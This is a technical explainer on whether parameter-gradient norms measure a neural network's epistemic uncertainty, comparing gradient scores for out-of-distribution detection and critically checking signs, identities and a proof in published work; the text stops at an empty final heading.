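# Parameter-gradient size as a measure of a neural network's epistemic uncertainty

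## What a parameter gradient is and what model uncertainty means

A neural network computes its output from an input and a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Slightly changing a trained network's weights changes its output a lot for some inputs and hardly at all for others. The parameter gradient measures this sensitivity, and several research groups have proposed using its size as a sign of uncertainty. They hope to detect when an input is unlike the network's training data, using a single trained network and without retraining it or seeing that data.

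The probability that a network assigns to its answer is not enough to determine its epistemic uncertainty. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) describes an idealised two-class problem in which a network gives one class a probability of 1 at a point far from all its training data. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives the example of EfficientNet, a 2019 image classifier that wrongly labelled a test photograph "stone wall" with a probability of 88%. The training data may also be unavailable. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) points out that developers of large language models usually keep this data private even when they publish the weights. *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification For Pre-trained Neural Networks* (Wang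 and Ji, 2024) proposes that a method should need no training or validation data, leave the weights unchanged, and work with any architecture or training technique.

### From an input to its gradient

Take a classifier that sorts images into C classes, and write θ for all its weights together. An image passes through a series of layers, and the last layer produces one number per class, the logits z₁ to z_C. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

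p_c = exp(z_c) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

During training each image comes with a correct class y, and the usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y. It is zero when the network gives the correct class a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards 0. Backpropagation then applies the chain rule of calculus from the loss back through the layers, and in one backward pass it yields the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight. These derivatives, collected in a vector with one entry per weight, are the parameter gradient at that image, ∇L. Training uses it to change the weights:

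θ′ = θ − η ∇L

Here η is the learning rate, a small positive number. The gradient's direction determines which way the weights move, and its length times η determines how far.

A researcher can do the same calculation after training. They run the network forwards and backwards on a new input and record only the size of the gradient, leaving the weights unchanged. A new input comes without its correct label, so the researcher has to differentiate something other than the loss for that label, such as a loss with a substitute label or the predicted probability p_c. The gradient of p_c is the prediction gradient, g. Gradient scores differ mainly in the choice of quantity to differentiate.

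A network with only two weights can illustrate these quantities. Its output is the probability of class 1, p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), where σ is the logistic function, the two-class form of softmax. With weights (1, −1) and input (2, 1), w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = 1 and p is about 0.73. If class 1 is the correct answer, the gradient of the loss is −(1 − p)(x₁, x₂), or roughly (−0.54, −0.27). Its length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is 0.60. A single training step with a learning rate of 0.1 would raise p from 0.73 to 0.76. The prediction gradient is p(1 − p)(x₁, x₂), or roughly (0.39, 0.20), with a length of 0.44. In a modern network the gradient has millions or billions of entries, but its length is still one number, and a gradient score is a number of this kind.

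In *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, Lee and AlRegib (2020) connect gradient size to familiarity by starting from training, where a wide gap between prediction and label produces a large update. They therefore treat the gradient as the amount of change the model would need to represent the input properly. A trained network should need little change for inputs that resemble its training data, and more for inputs that do not. Wang and Ji similarly describe gradients as the adjustments needed to represent an input accurately. This explanation is still an intuition rather than an argument, and it does not yet define "familiar".

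### Randomness and ignorance

A network may spread its probability over several answers for reasons other than unfamiliarity. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference with two questions: whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili may put the chance at one half both times. The coin toss is random, so even a perfect model of it can only give probabilities. This uncertainty is aleatoric, and more data cannot remove it. A dictionary would settle the meaning of "kichwa", so the uncertainty about it is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge and more data could reduce it.

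The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on how the problem is set up. If two classes overlap when a classifier sees one measurement per object, the overlap looks like irreducible noise, but a second measurement may separate them completely. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty, likewise notes that more examples of the same kind leave aleatoric uncertainty unchanged, while extra features can lower it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman add that extra features also make the model harder to fit, so epistemic uncertainty rises as aleatoric uncertainty falls. The distinction is therefore usable only once the inputs, outputs and class of models are fixed, as they are for a trained network.

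### Disagreement among plausible weights

Training ends with a single setting of the weights, though many other settings would have fitted the training data D about as well. Bayesian statistics keeps track of all of them through the posterior, the probability distribution over weight settings once the data have been taken into account. Bayes' rule gives it up to a constant:

p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ) p(θ)

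The first factor on the right is the likelihood, the probability of the training labels under the weights θ. The second is the prior, what one assumed about the weights beforehand. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Laplace Redux* that ordinary training fits this scheme. The cross-entropy loss summed over the training set is the negative logarithm of the likelihood, and weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, corresponds to a Gaussian prior centred on zero. Minimising the loss and this penalty together leads to a peak of the posterior, but training does not return the width of the posterior around that peak.

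The width shows how much the training data leave undetermined. Suppose two weight settings fit the training data equally well. On one new image, both give "cat" a probability of 0.9. On another, the first setting gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1. The training data don't determine the prediction for this second image, but labelled examples similar to it would rule out one of the settings. Disagreement among plausible weight settings is therefore the part of the uncertainty that more data would remove, which is why it is the standard measure of epistemic uncertainty. The amount of disagreement varies from input to input, even though the posterior is the same for all of them.

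Averaging the predictions over the posterior hides this information. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin that is certainly fair with a coin about which nothing is known, so that every bias from 0 to 1 is equally probable. The averaged probability of heads is one half in both cases. The variance tells them apart. For a class c whose probability under the weights θ is p, the law of total variance splits the variance of the outcome into two parts:

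total variance = E[p(1 − p)] + Var[p]

The expectation E and the variance Var on the right are taken over the posterior. The first term is the aleatoric part and the second is the epistemic part. Grünefeld and colleagues build their gradient score on this split. For the fair coin, the formula gives 0.25 = 0.25 + 0. For the unknown coin, it gives 0.25 = 0.167 + 0.083, so a third of the variance is epistemic.

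Disagreement is more commonly expressed with entropy than with variance, and its epistemic part is then the mutual information between the prediction and the weights. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, warn that this quantity only estimates how far the predictive uncertainty would fall with unlimited data, and that the estimate can be badly wrong. Definitions of epistemic uncertainty also differ. If a coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability, its variance is again 0.25, the highest value possible, but now all of it is epistemic. *Position* (2025), a critique of uncertainty measures for language-model agents, discusses a case where learning has likewise narrowed the candidates to two models. The epistemic uncertainty is large if defined by disagreement, but close to zero if defined by the number of models still possible.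 Another definition is based only on the distance from well-covered regions of the data. The choice of definition matters for gradient scores because the Bayesian argument for them concerns disagreement, while most of the experiments on them use inputs from outside the training distribution.

### What the standard methods require

Measuring disagreement directly requires several plausible weight settings, and each established way of getting them requires something that a person with an already trained network may not have. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed deep ensembles for this purpose in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. This method requires training several networks from different random starting points, five by default. Monte Carlo dropout (Gal and Ghahramani) runs the same input through one network many times while switching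 off random units, and the network must have been trained with units switched off in this way. The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian distribution around the trained weights. It needs no retraining, but it does need the training data, because its parameter covariance Σ is the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which is a sum over the training examples. The number of entries in the full Hessian is the square of the number of weights, so practitioners approximate it or apply the method to the last layer only.

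Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is the most faithful method, but it also requires the most computation. It draws samples that approach the true posterior if it runs for long enough. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) applied HMC to practical network architectures, including a 20-layer image classifier, and spread the work over 512 specialised processors. A single sample can require tens of thousands of passes through the training set.

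Computing a gradient score takes one forward and one backward pass through the unmodified network. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that target common misconceptions, Grünefeld and colleagues computed their score 46 to 107 times as fast as methods that sample several answers from a language model, excluding the time to generate the original answer. This speed is useful only if the score tracks uncertainty.

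### How researchers test a score

Real data come with correct labels but rarely with correct uncertainties, as Lakshminarayanan and colleagues note, so most tests of an uncertainty score are indirect. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) set out the two tests that the field still relies on. In out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, researchers mix in-distribution inputs, which come from the same source as the training data, with inputs from another source, and check whether the score separates them. For example, they might show pictures of house numbers to a network trained on photographs of animals and vehicles. In error prediction, all the inputs may come from the training source, and the score should be higher where the network answers wrongly. Neither test isolates epistemic uncertainty, because a network can err on a familiar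 input when the outcome is random, and researchers disagree about whether unfamiliar inputs must be epistemically uncertain.

The third test compares the score with the posterior variance itself, estimated with a reference method such as HMC. This is the right quantity to compare against, and the test is needed because good benchmark results do not prove that a method approximates the true posterior, as Izmailov and colleagues stress. But the test is limited to small problems, since Grünefeld and colleagues could run HMC only up to about a million weights, far fewer than a language model has. The reference is also imperfect. In the experiments of Izmailov and colleagues, separate HMC runs agreed well on most predictions but clearly sampled from different distributions for some individual weights.

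The usual summary figures for the two indirect tests are AUROC and FPR95, which recent benchmarks such as *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a collection of medical imaging tests, still report. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The positive cases can be the unfamiliar inputs in OOD detection and the wrong answers in error prediction. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) defines FPR95 as the share of OOD inputs that a detector wrongly accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the in-distribution inputs, so lower is better.

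A detector can have an AUROC of 0.85 and still miss half of the OOD inputs when it is set to accept 95% of the in-distribution ones. Suppose twenty in-distribution inputs have gradient scores of 1 to 20, one at each whole number, and four OOD inputs have scores of 10.5, 18.5, 25 and 30. There are 80 ways to pair an OOD input with an in-distribution one, and the OOD input has the higher score in 10 + 18 + 20 + 20 = 68 of them, so the AUROC is 68/80 = 0.85. To accept 95% of the in-distribution inputs, the detector must accept every score up to 19. It therefore also accepts two of the four OOD inputs, those at 10.5 and 18.5, which makes the FPR95 50%.

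Both figures depend only on the order of the scores. Multiplying every score by a thousand would change neither, so a high AUROC is no evidence that a score has the right magnitude as a variance. The direction of the order does matter. An AUROC of 0.15 would mean that familiar inputs tend to have the larger gradients, and a researcher who knew this beforehand could treat small gradients as the sign of unfamiliarity and reach 0.85. This can happen with gradients, because researchers have designed some scores expecting unfamiliar inputs to give large gradients and others expecting them to give small ones.

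## The different gradient scores and the opposite directions they predict

A new input comes without a label, so every gradient score must use the gradient of some function other than the training loss. The choice of function determines whether an unfamiliar input should have a large or small gradient.

Most of the scores keep the cross-entropy loss but replace the missing label with a target t, a list of C numbers that sum to 1. The loss is then −Σₖ tₖ log pₖ. A one-hot target, which has a 1 for class y and zeros elsewhere, gives the ordinary loss −log p_y. The uniform target u assigns 1/C to every class. The scores also use different measures of gradient size, including the L2 norm, which is the gradient's ordinary length, and the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

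### What each score differentiates

The simplest substitute for the correct label is the network's own answer. Oberdiek, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2018), in *Classification Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks Based on Gradient Information*, take the class ŷ with the highest probability, treat it as correct, and compute

S_pred = ‖∇(−log p_ŷ)‖

They take a large gradient norm to mean that the network would need major re-learning even if its prediction were true, which they call "re-learning-stress". If the network already gives its answer a probability near 1, the gradient is close to zero because there is almost nothing to learn from that answer. They computed the L1 and L2 norms, the smallest and largest entries, and several other statistics, both for single layers and for the whole network. The mean, skewness and kurtosis of the entries were unsuitable as scores on their own.

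Lee and AlRegib use a label that the network never met in training. They call it a confounding label, and it can be any list of zeros and ones that does not contain exactly one 1. They explain it with a network that has learned to tell dogs from horses and now receives the label "car". If the picture is familiar, the network already has the features to describe it and only has to connect them with the new label. If the picture is unfamiliar, the network must learn new features as well, so the update should be larger. Their experiments use a label of all ones with binary cross-entropy, a loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. When every answer is yes, it reduces to

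L_conf = −(1/C) Σₖ log pₖ

They then record the squared L2 norm of the gradient separately for each set of weights in the network. A small second network takes these norms as input and classifies the image as familiar or unfamiliar.

Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, start from the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the uniform distribution and the prediction, which measures how far the prediction is from giving every class the same probability:

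D(u ‖ p) = −(1/C) Σₖ log pₖ − log C

The last term is constant and drops out of the gradient. What remains is the gradient of the cross-entropy for the uniform target, which is also the average of the loss gradients for all C labels. Their score, GradNorm, is its L1 norm:

S_GN = ‖ (1/C) Σₖ ∇(−log pₖ) ‖₁

The recommended version of GradNorm uses the gradient with respect to only the last layer's weights. On a familiar input, the prediction usually concentrates on one class, so it is far from uniform and the gradient should be large. GradNorm therefore treats a small gradient as a sign that the input is unfamiliar.

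The network's own probabilities can also determine how much each possible label counts. Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, compute the norm for every label and average the norms with these probabilities as weights. They call the result ExGrad:

S_EG = Σₖ pₖ ‖∇ log pₖ‖

GradNorm averages the gradients before taking the norm, so gradients that point in opposite directions cancel, while ExGrad avoids this by taking the norms before averaging. Igoe and colleagues also tried the two remaining combinations of order and weighting, which Wang and Ji call UNGrad and NEGrad. UNGrad averages the norms with equal weight for every label. NEGrad averages the gradients, weighted by the network's own probabilities, and then takes the norm.

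Wang and Ji propose a variant of ExGrad called REGrad:

S_RE = Σₖ √pₖ ‖∇ log pₖ‖₂²

The square root keeps a highly probable class from dominating the others, since a class with a probability of 0.01 gets a weight of 0.1. The full method also multiplies the gradient norm of layer l by exp(λl), with a positive constant λ, so that later layers count for more. Before taking the norm, it averages the gradients over the input and 100 slightly noisy copies.

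Grünefeld and colleagues differentiate the probability p_c instead of a loss. Their score is the squared L2 norm of the prediction gradient, ‖g‖² with g = ∇p_c, which they derive as an approximation to the variance of p_c under the posterior. By the chain rule, ∇p_c = p_c ∇ log p_c, so the prediction gradient is the gradient of the log-probability scaled by the probability. ExGrad therefore equals Σₖ ‖∇pₖ‖, the sum of the prediction-gradient norms over all classes.

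A language model produces a sequence of T tokens (words or pieces of words), each with its own probability. The probability of the whole sequence shrinks exponentially with its length, so Grünefeld and colleagues differentiate the mean of the token probabilities instead. If g_t is the prediction gradient for token t, the score is

‖ḡ‖² = (1/T²) ( Σₜ ‖g_t‖² + Σ_{t≠s} g_tᵀ g_s )

The second sum contains the products between the gradients of different tokens. Suppose an answer has two tokens, and each has a gradient of length 1. The score is 1 if the two gradients point the same way, 0.5 if they are at right angles, and 0 if they point in opposite directions. The score therefore depends on whether a change to the weights would move the token probabilities together. It also depends on the answer's length. When the token gradients are all at right angles and equally long, the score is proportional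 to 1/T, so a long answer scores lower than a short one.

### The gradient of the last layer

In the last layer the gradient has a simple form that makes the scores easy to compare. Let h be the list of features that the earlier layers pass to the last one, so that the logits are z = Wh + b, where W holds the weights and b the biases. Differentiating the cross-entropy with respect to one logit gives

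∂L/∂zⱼ = −Σₖ tₖ (δₖⱼ − pⱼ) = pⱼ − tⱼ

Here δₖⱼ is 1 when k = j and 0 otherwise, and the last step uses the fact that the target sums to 1. The logit zⱼ depends on the weight Wⱼᵢ through the term Wⱼᵢhᵢ, so the derivative with respect to that weight is (pⱼ − tⱼ)hᵢ. For all the weights together,

∇_W L = (p − t) hᵀ

Each entry of the gradient matrix is a prediction error times a feature, so the matrix's L1 norm is ‖p − t‖₁ · ‖h‖₁. For a one-hot target at class k, the first factor is 2(1 − pₖ), because the absolute error at class k is 1 − pₖ and the absolute errors at the other classes sum to the same amount.

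An illustrative example with three classes shows the two scores ranking inputs in opposite orders. On a familiar input the network is confident, with p = (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and ‖h‖₁ = 10 for its features. On an unfamiliar input it is unsure, with p = (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) and ‖h‖₁ = 6. The familiar input has larger features to match the tendency Huang and colleagues found in their networks. The score for the predicted label is 2 × 0.02 × 10 = 0.4 on the familiar input and 2 × 0.60 × 6 = 7.2 on the unfamiliar one. For GradNorm, the absolute differences from one third add up to 1.293 on the familiar input and 0.167 on the unfamiliar one, so the scores are 12.9 and 1.0.

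| Score | L1 norm in the last layer | Familiar input | Unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss for the predicted label | 2(1 − p_ŷ) ‖h‖₁ | 0.4 | 7.2 |
| GradNorm | ‖p − u‖₁ ‖h‖₁ | 12.9 | 1.0 |
| ExGrad | 2 Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ) ‖h‖₁ | 0.79 | 7.9 |
| Prediction gradient, predicted class | 2 p_ŷ(1 − p_ŷ) ‖h‖₁ | 0.39 | 2.9 |
| UNGrad | 2(1 − 1/C) ‖h‖₁ | 13.3 | 8.0 |
| NEGrad | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GradNorm and the loss for the predicted label rank the two inputs in opposite orders, although both measure the same prediction. For three classes, the possible predictions form a triangle, with certainty at the corners and the uniform distribution in the centre. The predicted-label score increases with the distance to the nearest corner, and GradNorm with the distance to the centre. As a prediction becomes more confident, it moves towards a corner and away from the centre. With only two classes, the two distances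 add up to 1, so each score is 1 minus the other, apart from the size of the features.

UNGrad weights all C labels equally, so the factor 2(1 − pₖ) averages to 2(1 − 1/C) whatever the predicted probabilities are. Its last-layer L1 form therefore measures only the size of the features.

The formula extends to earlier layers as Jᵀ(p − t), where J contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to that layer's weights. The prediction error p − t is the same in every layer, but J varies with the layer and the input.

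### Opposite expectations from nearly the same loss

If the pₖ are softmax probabilities in both, the all-ones loss L_conf and the divergence behind GradNorm differ only by the constant log C, so their gradients are identical. Yet Lee and AlRegib expect this gradient to be larger on unfamiliar inputs, while Huang and colleagues expect it to be larger on familiar ones. Igoe and colleagues pointed out this contradiction. Binary cross-entropy commonly passes each logit through its own logistic function σ instead of a softmax. The gradients then no longer match exactly, because the derivative of L_conf with respect to logit k is −(1 − σ(zₖ))/C instead of pₖ − 1/C.

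The two expectations concern different factors of the gradient. Lee and AlRegib's is based on the features that the network would have to learn, which is a claim about the whole network. The expectation behind GradNorm is based on the prediction error, and it holds only if the network is confident on familiar inputs and unsure on unfamiliar ones. Igoe and colleagues dispute the reasoning about features. They argue that a gradient at a single input only indicates how to change the output there, so the network could fit the artificial label without learning anything general about images of that kind.

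Huang and colleagues tested how the target affects the score. On a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they computed the last-layer gradient with the uniform target and again with the predicted label. Familiar images had larger gradients than unfamiliar ones with the uniform target, but smaller gradients with the predicted label. They note that the second result is expected, since training minimises the loss for the correct label. The predicted label separated the two groups poorly because their gradient sizes overlapped heavily. On unfamiliar photographs of scenes from the SUN collection, the predicted-label score had an FPR95 of about 95%, no better than guessing, compared with 46% for GradNorm.

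The choice of layers or norm is unlikely to explain the disagreement by itself. GradNorm uses the L1 norm of one layer's gradient, while Lee and AlRegib use squared L2 norms from all layers. Familiar images still had the larger gradients when Huang and colleagues included every layer, and also when they replaced the L1 norm with the L2 norm. The AUROC was 86% for the last layer alone and 81% for all layers, and switching to the L2 norm lowered it to 79%.

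The evidence for larger gradients on unfamiliar inputs is weaker than the detection results of Lee and AlRegib suggest. They report an AUROC of 99.8% for a network trained on CIFAR-10, small photographs of animals and vehicles, with the house numbers of SVHN as the unfamiliar images. But they trained their second network on gradients from both sets of images, so it could learn to separate them whichever set had the larger gradients. Their evidence that unfamiliar images give larger gradients comes from a different experiment, in which they trained an 18-layer classifier on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The gradients were clearly smaller on new MNIST digits than on four collections of colour images, by an amount that varied between layers. The pixel values could explain this difference, regardless of what the network had learned. In the first layer, J is proportional to the pixel values,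 and MNIST images are mostly black. If black pixels enter the network as zeros, they contribute nothing to the gradient of that layer's weights.

The two opposite readings also share the name GradNorm. The GradNorm detector in pytorch-ood, a software library for OOD detection, follows Lee and AlRegib, whose paper is cited in *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.gradnorm*. The detector applies softmax, computes the binary cross-entropy with a label of all ones, sums the squared L2 norms of the gradients over all the weights, and treats a high total as a sign that the input is OOD. Because it does not divide the loss by C, its gradient is C times the one used in the GradNorm of Huang and colleagues. This constant factor does not change the ranking of inputs, but the opposite reading reverses it. Anyone who mistakes this detector for Huang's method will flag familiar inputs as outliers wherever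 Huang's finding holds.

Huang's finding does not hold for every architecture either. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports GradNorm's AUROC for two networks trained on ImageNet and tested on very different images. It is 90.3% for ResNet50, a convolutional network, but only 41.8% for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. An AUROC below 50% means that unfamiliar images tended to have the larger gradients. Wang and Ji also found that vision transformers had larger gradients on unfamiliar images, in four tests with networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

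The last-layer formula suggests how the direction can change when there are many classes. If a network spreads its probability evenly over 20 of 1,000 classes, the factor ‖p − u‖₁ is 1.96, close to the 1.998 of a fully certain prediction. The ranking therefore depends mostly on the size of the features, and familiar images may not have larger features in every architecture.

### Checking the sign in published tables

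An AUROC far below 50% can mean that a score was read in the wrong direction. Wang and Ji report eight such AUROCs for GradNorm with convolutional networks, all between 10.6% and 27.5%. The AUROC is 10.7% for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN, which would place GradNorm among the worst methods in their comparison.

They almost certainly counted a large GradNorm as a sign of uncertainty, the opposite of what its inventors intended. They describe all gradient methods as based on the idea that unfamiliar inputs need larger adjustments, and their description of the GradNorm baseline mentions a choice between the L1 and L2 norms but no change of sign. Their calibration test supports this explanation. The test ranks predictions from certain to uncertain, and its result is negative when the network is less accurate on the predictions ranked as more certain. GradNorm's result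 is negative on all four datasets.

With the sign reversed, the 10.7% becomes 89.3%, and GradNorm's mean over the eight tests rises from 18.6% to 81.4%. This is still below the 88.3% of ExGrad and the 91.1% of Wang and Ji's full method. Their method is therefore still the best on average, but much of its reported lead over GradNorm comes from the sign. For a network trained on CIFAR-100 with SVHN as the unfamiliar data, the reversed GradNorm even beats their method, with 89.3% against 88.1%, the highest score in their table for that test.

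Other results for CIFAR-10 against SVHN agree with the reversed sign. Huang and colleagues report 96.7% with their own GradNorm, and Igoe and colleagues report 99.5% for the last layer. But the 89.3% result does not prove that GradNorm is reliable on CIFAR-10. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), which compares many detectors under the same conditions, tests it on an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. GradNorm averages only 57.6% on datasets very different from the training images and 54.9% on datasets more similar to them.

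The tables of Igoe and colleagues need a similar check. Their stated rule flags an input as OOD when its score exceeds a threshold. Yet in the same table they report AUROCs of 93.5% for Σₖ |1/C − pₖ|, which is large for confident predictions, and 93.3% for Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ), which is small for them. Both could not be far above 50% under a single rule, so the group must have reversed one score before computing its AUROC. For a later comparison they note that Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ) runs opposite to the other output scores and use 1 − Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ) instead, but they do not state which direction they used for each gradient score. The table's figures show how well a score separates the inputs once the better direction has been chosen, and a user without OOD examples has no results from which to choose it.

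The figures for NEGrad have a more serious problem, because this score is zero for every input. The reason is that probabilities always sum to 1, whatever the weights are:

Σₖ pₖ ∇ log pₖ = Σₖ ∇pₖ = ∇(Σₖ pₖ) = ∇1 = 0

The identity holds in every layer of any network with a softmax output, because a small change to the weights can shift probability from one class to another but cannot change the total. In the three-class example, the gradient for each label is large, but the average of the three gradients, weighted by the network's own probabilities, is exactly zero.

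Igoe and colleagues nevertheless report a mean AUROC of 0.725 for NEGrad with gradients from all layers and 0.741 with the last layer only. If their program computed the formula as printed, these figures can only reflect rounding error. This is an inference from the identity, and the paper does not discuss it. Computers round numbers to a limited precision, so terms that should cancel leave a tiny remainder, which tends to be larger when the terms are larger. The terms are larger when the network is unsure, so the remainder would help somewhat to separate inputs. Alternatively, the program may have also differentiated the weights pₖ in the average. It would then have computed the gradient of the prediction's entropy, which is a different score and is generally not zero.

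In Wang and Ji's results, NEGrad also seems to lack a stable meaning. Its AUROCs range from 30% to 73% and average 47%, with the two highest for the network trained on CIFAR-10 and the two lowest for the one trained on SVHN. Beating NEGrad is therefore no evidence that a new method improves on earlier gradient scores.

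## The argument that trained networks have small gradients on familiar inputs

The idea that unfamiliar inputs give large gradients has so far rested on the intuition that a network needs little change when it already represents an input well. Wang and Ji turn this intuition into a theorem for familiar inputs only. According to their Proposition 3.4, the gradient of a well-trained network is exactly zero at an in-distribution input and at every input close to it.

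### The premises and the proof

Wang and Ji give the proof in an appendix, where they add assumptions that the proposition itself leaves out. For an in-distribution input x, the premises are:

1. The training set contains unlimited data near x, spread evenly over a small ball centred on x.
2. The network is flexible enough to fit these data.
3. Training has brought the weights to θ*, the setting that maximises the likelihood of the data in the ball.
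4. Every input in the ball has the same label y.

The conclusion is that ∇ log p_y = 0 at x and everywhere else in the ball.

The proof starts from ordinary calculus. At a maximum of the likelihood, its derivative with respect to every weight is zero, so the gradients of the training inputs in the ball add up to zero:

Σ ∇ log p_y(x + Δx) = 0

Here Δx is the displacement of a training input from x. The equation constrains only the sum, so large gradients that point in opposite directions would also satisfy it.

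To get from the sum to the single input x, Wang and Ji use the smallness of the ball. The gradient at x + Δx is then roughly the gradient at x plus MΔx, where the matrix M contains the derivatives of the gradient with respect to the input. This step needs the shared label, because with different labels the terms would be gradients of different functions. With n training inputs in the ball, the sum becomes

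n ∇ log p_y(x) + M Σ Δx = 0

In a symmetric ball every displacement has an opposite one, so ΣΔx = 0 and the gradient at x must be zero.

The last step, from x to its neighbours, contains an error. The gradient at x + Δx is now roughly MΔx, and Wang and Ji argue that M is zero because it is the derivative of a quantity that equals zero. But they have shown only that this quantity is zero at x, and a function can be zero at a point without having zero slope there. For example, u − 3 is zero at u = 3, where its slope is 1. As printed, the proof therefore covers only the centre of the ball.

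The flexibility premise matters because training maximises the likelihood of the whole training set, while the proof uses weights that are optimal for one neighbourhood. In an inflexible network, gradients from different neighbourhoods can cancel without being small. For example, suppose a network's only weight is a bias, and it is trained on two equally large groups of inputs, the first always labelled 1 and the second always labelled 0. Its best prediction is 0.5 for every input. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logit is then −0.5 for each input in the first group and 0.5 for each input in the second, so the gradients sum to zero over the training set even though none of them is small.

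### Why one shared label leaves no finite optimum

In a softmax network with a bias for each class, the shared label is incompatible with the equation that starts the proof. The derivative of log p_y with respect to the bias of class y is 1 − p_y, which is positive at every input where the network is less than certain, so these derivatives cannot add up to zero. Raising the bias always improves the fit, so no finite setting of the weights is best, although Wang and Ji assume that θ* is not on the boundary of the parameter space.

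Measurements support this. *SGD Converges to Global Minimum in Deep Learning via Star-convex Path* (2019) tracked networks trained on CIFAR-10 with the cross-entropy loss. Once the loss was close to zero, the gradient was also nearly zero, but the weights kept growing, roughly with the logarithm of training time.

The derivative 1 − p_y also gives a simpler argument for most of Wang and Ji's conclusion. None of the terms 1 − p_y is negative, so if training pushes their sum towards zero, it pushes each term towards zero. The network's probability for the label then approaches 1 at every training input in the ball. The last-layer gradient also shrinks, provided the features do not grow faster than the prediction error falls. This argument does not require a symmetric ball or an approximation around its centre.

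The repaired argument, however, attributes the small gradient to the network's confidence, so it gives no reason to think that the gradient contains anything beyond the predicted probability. It also covers only scores that use the learned label or weight the labels by their probabilities, such as the predicted-label score and ExGrad. It does not cover the GradNorm of Huang and colleagues, in which the prediction error is largest when the network is certain.

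### When the labels are random

The same input can often have different outcomes. Suppose, as an illustration, that a disease develops in 70% of patients whose scans look like x, and that a network predicts whether it will. With unlimited data the best prediction is p = 0.7. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logit is p − y, which is −0.3 for a patient who develops the disease (y = 1) and 0.7 for one who does not (y = 0). The average gradient and the average size of the gradient are then

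0.7 × (−0.3) + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0

0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42

The weights are at their optimum and the gradients cancel, as the proof requires, but the gradient for a single label is nonzero. The full parameter gradient is also nonzero, unless the logit is insensitive to the weights.

More data would not lower the average gradient size of 0.42, but it would lower the epistemic uncertainty. After n observed patients, the posterior variance of the probability is about 0.21/n, which is 0.0021 for a hundred patients and 0.0000021 for a hundred thousand. For scans that the network has seen equally often but that lead to the disease in 99% of patients, the average gradient size is 2 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.02. If the logits are equally sensitive, a gradient score would rate the first kind of scan as 21 times as uncertain, although the network has trained on equally many of each.

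The score here measures aleatoric uncertainty. At the logit, ExGrad computes 2p(1 − p), which is twice the aleatoric term in the law of total variance. The score for the predicted label is 0.3 and the prediction gradient is 0.21, and unlimited data would not lower either value.

How much this matters depends on the data. Defazio (2025) notes in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* that on MNIST and CIFAR-10 the gradient norm often comes close to zero by the end of training. He does not expect this on newer problems such as language modelling, even near a minimum, because the labels are inherently noisy. A text can continue in many ways, and the label is only one of the words that could come next. Wang and Ji ran their main tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, small image datasets in which most pictures have one clear label, so their premise of a shared label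 is more plausible there than for a language model.

### From the log-probability to the output

Wang and Ji state the proposition in the main text for f, which they introduce as the neural network, but in the proof they set f equal to log p_y, the log-probability of the label. A reader of the main text alone could conclude that the gradient of a network's output vanishes on familiar inputs, which is false in general.

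Linear regression is the simplest counterexample. The output is f = wᵀx, so its gradient with respect to the weights w is x itself. For the input (3, 4), this gradient has length 5 throughout training. The gradient of the squared-error loss ½(f − y)² is (f − y)x, which training can drive to zero by making the prediction f match the target y.

The same holds for the last layer of any network whose output is a plain number, such as a predicted price. The derivative of that output with respect to the last-layer weights is the feature vector h, and training does not generally make the features of familiar inputs small. For a classifier's probabilities, ∇p_y = p_y ∇ log p_y, so the prediction gradient vanishes along with the gradient of the log-probability when the network becomes certain, but it does not vanish when the outcome is random.

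### What ordinary training does to the premises

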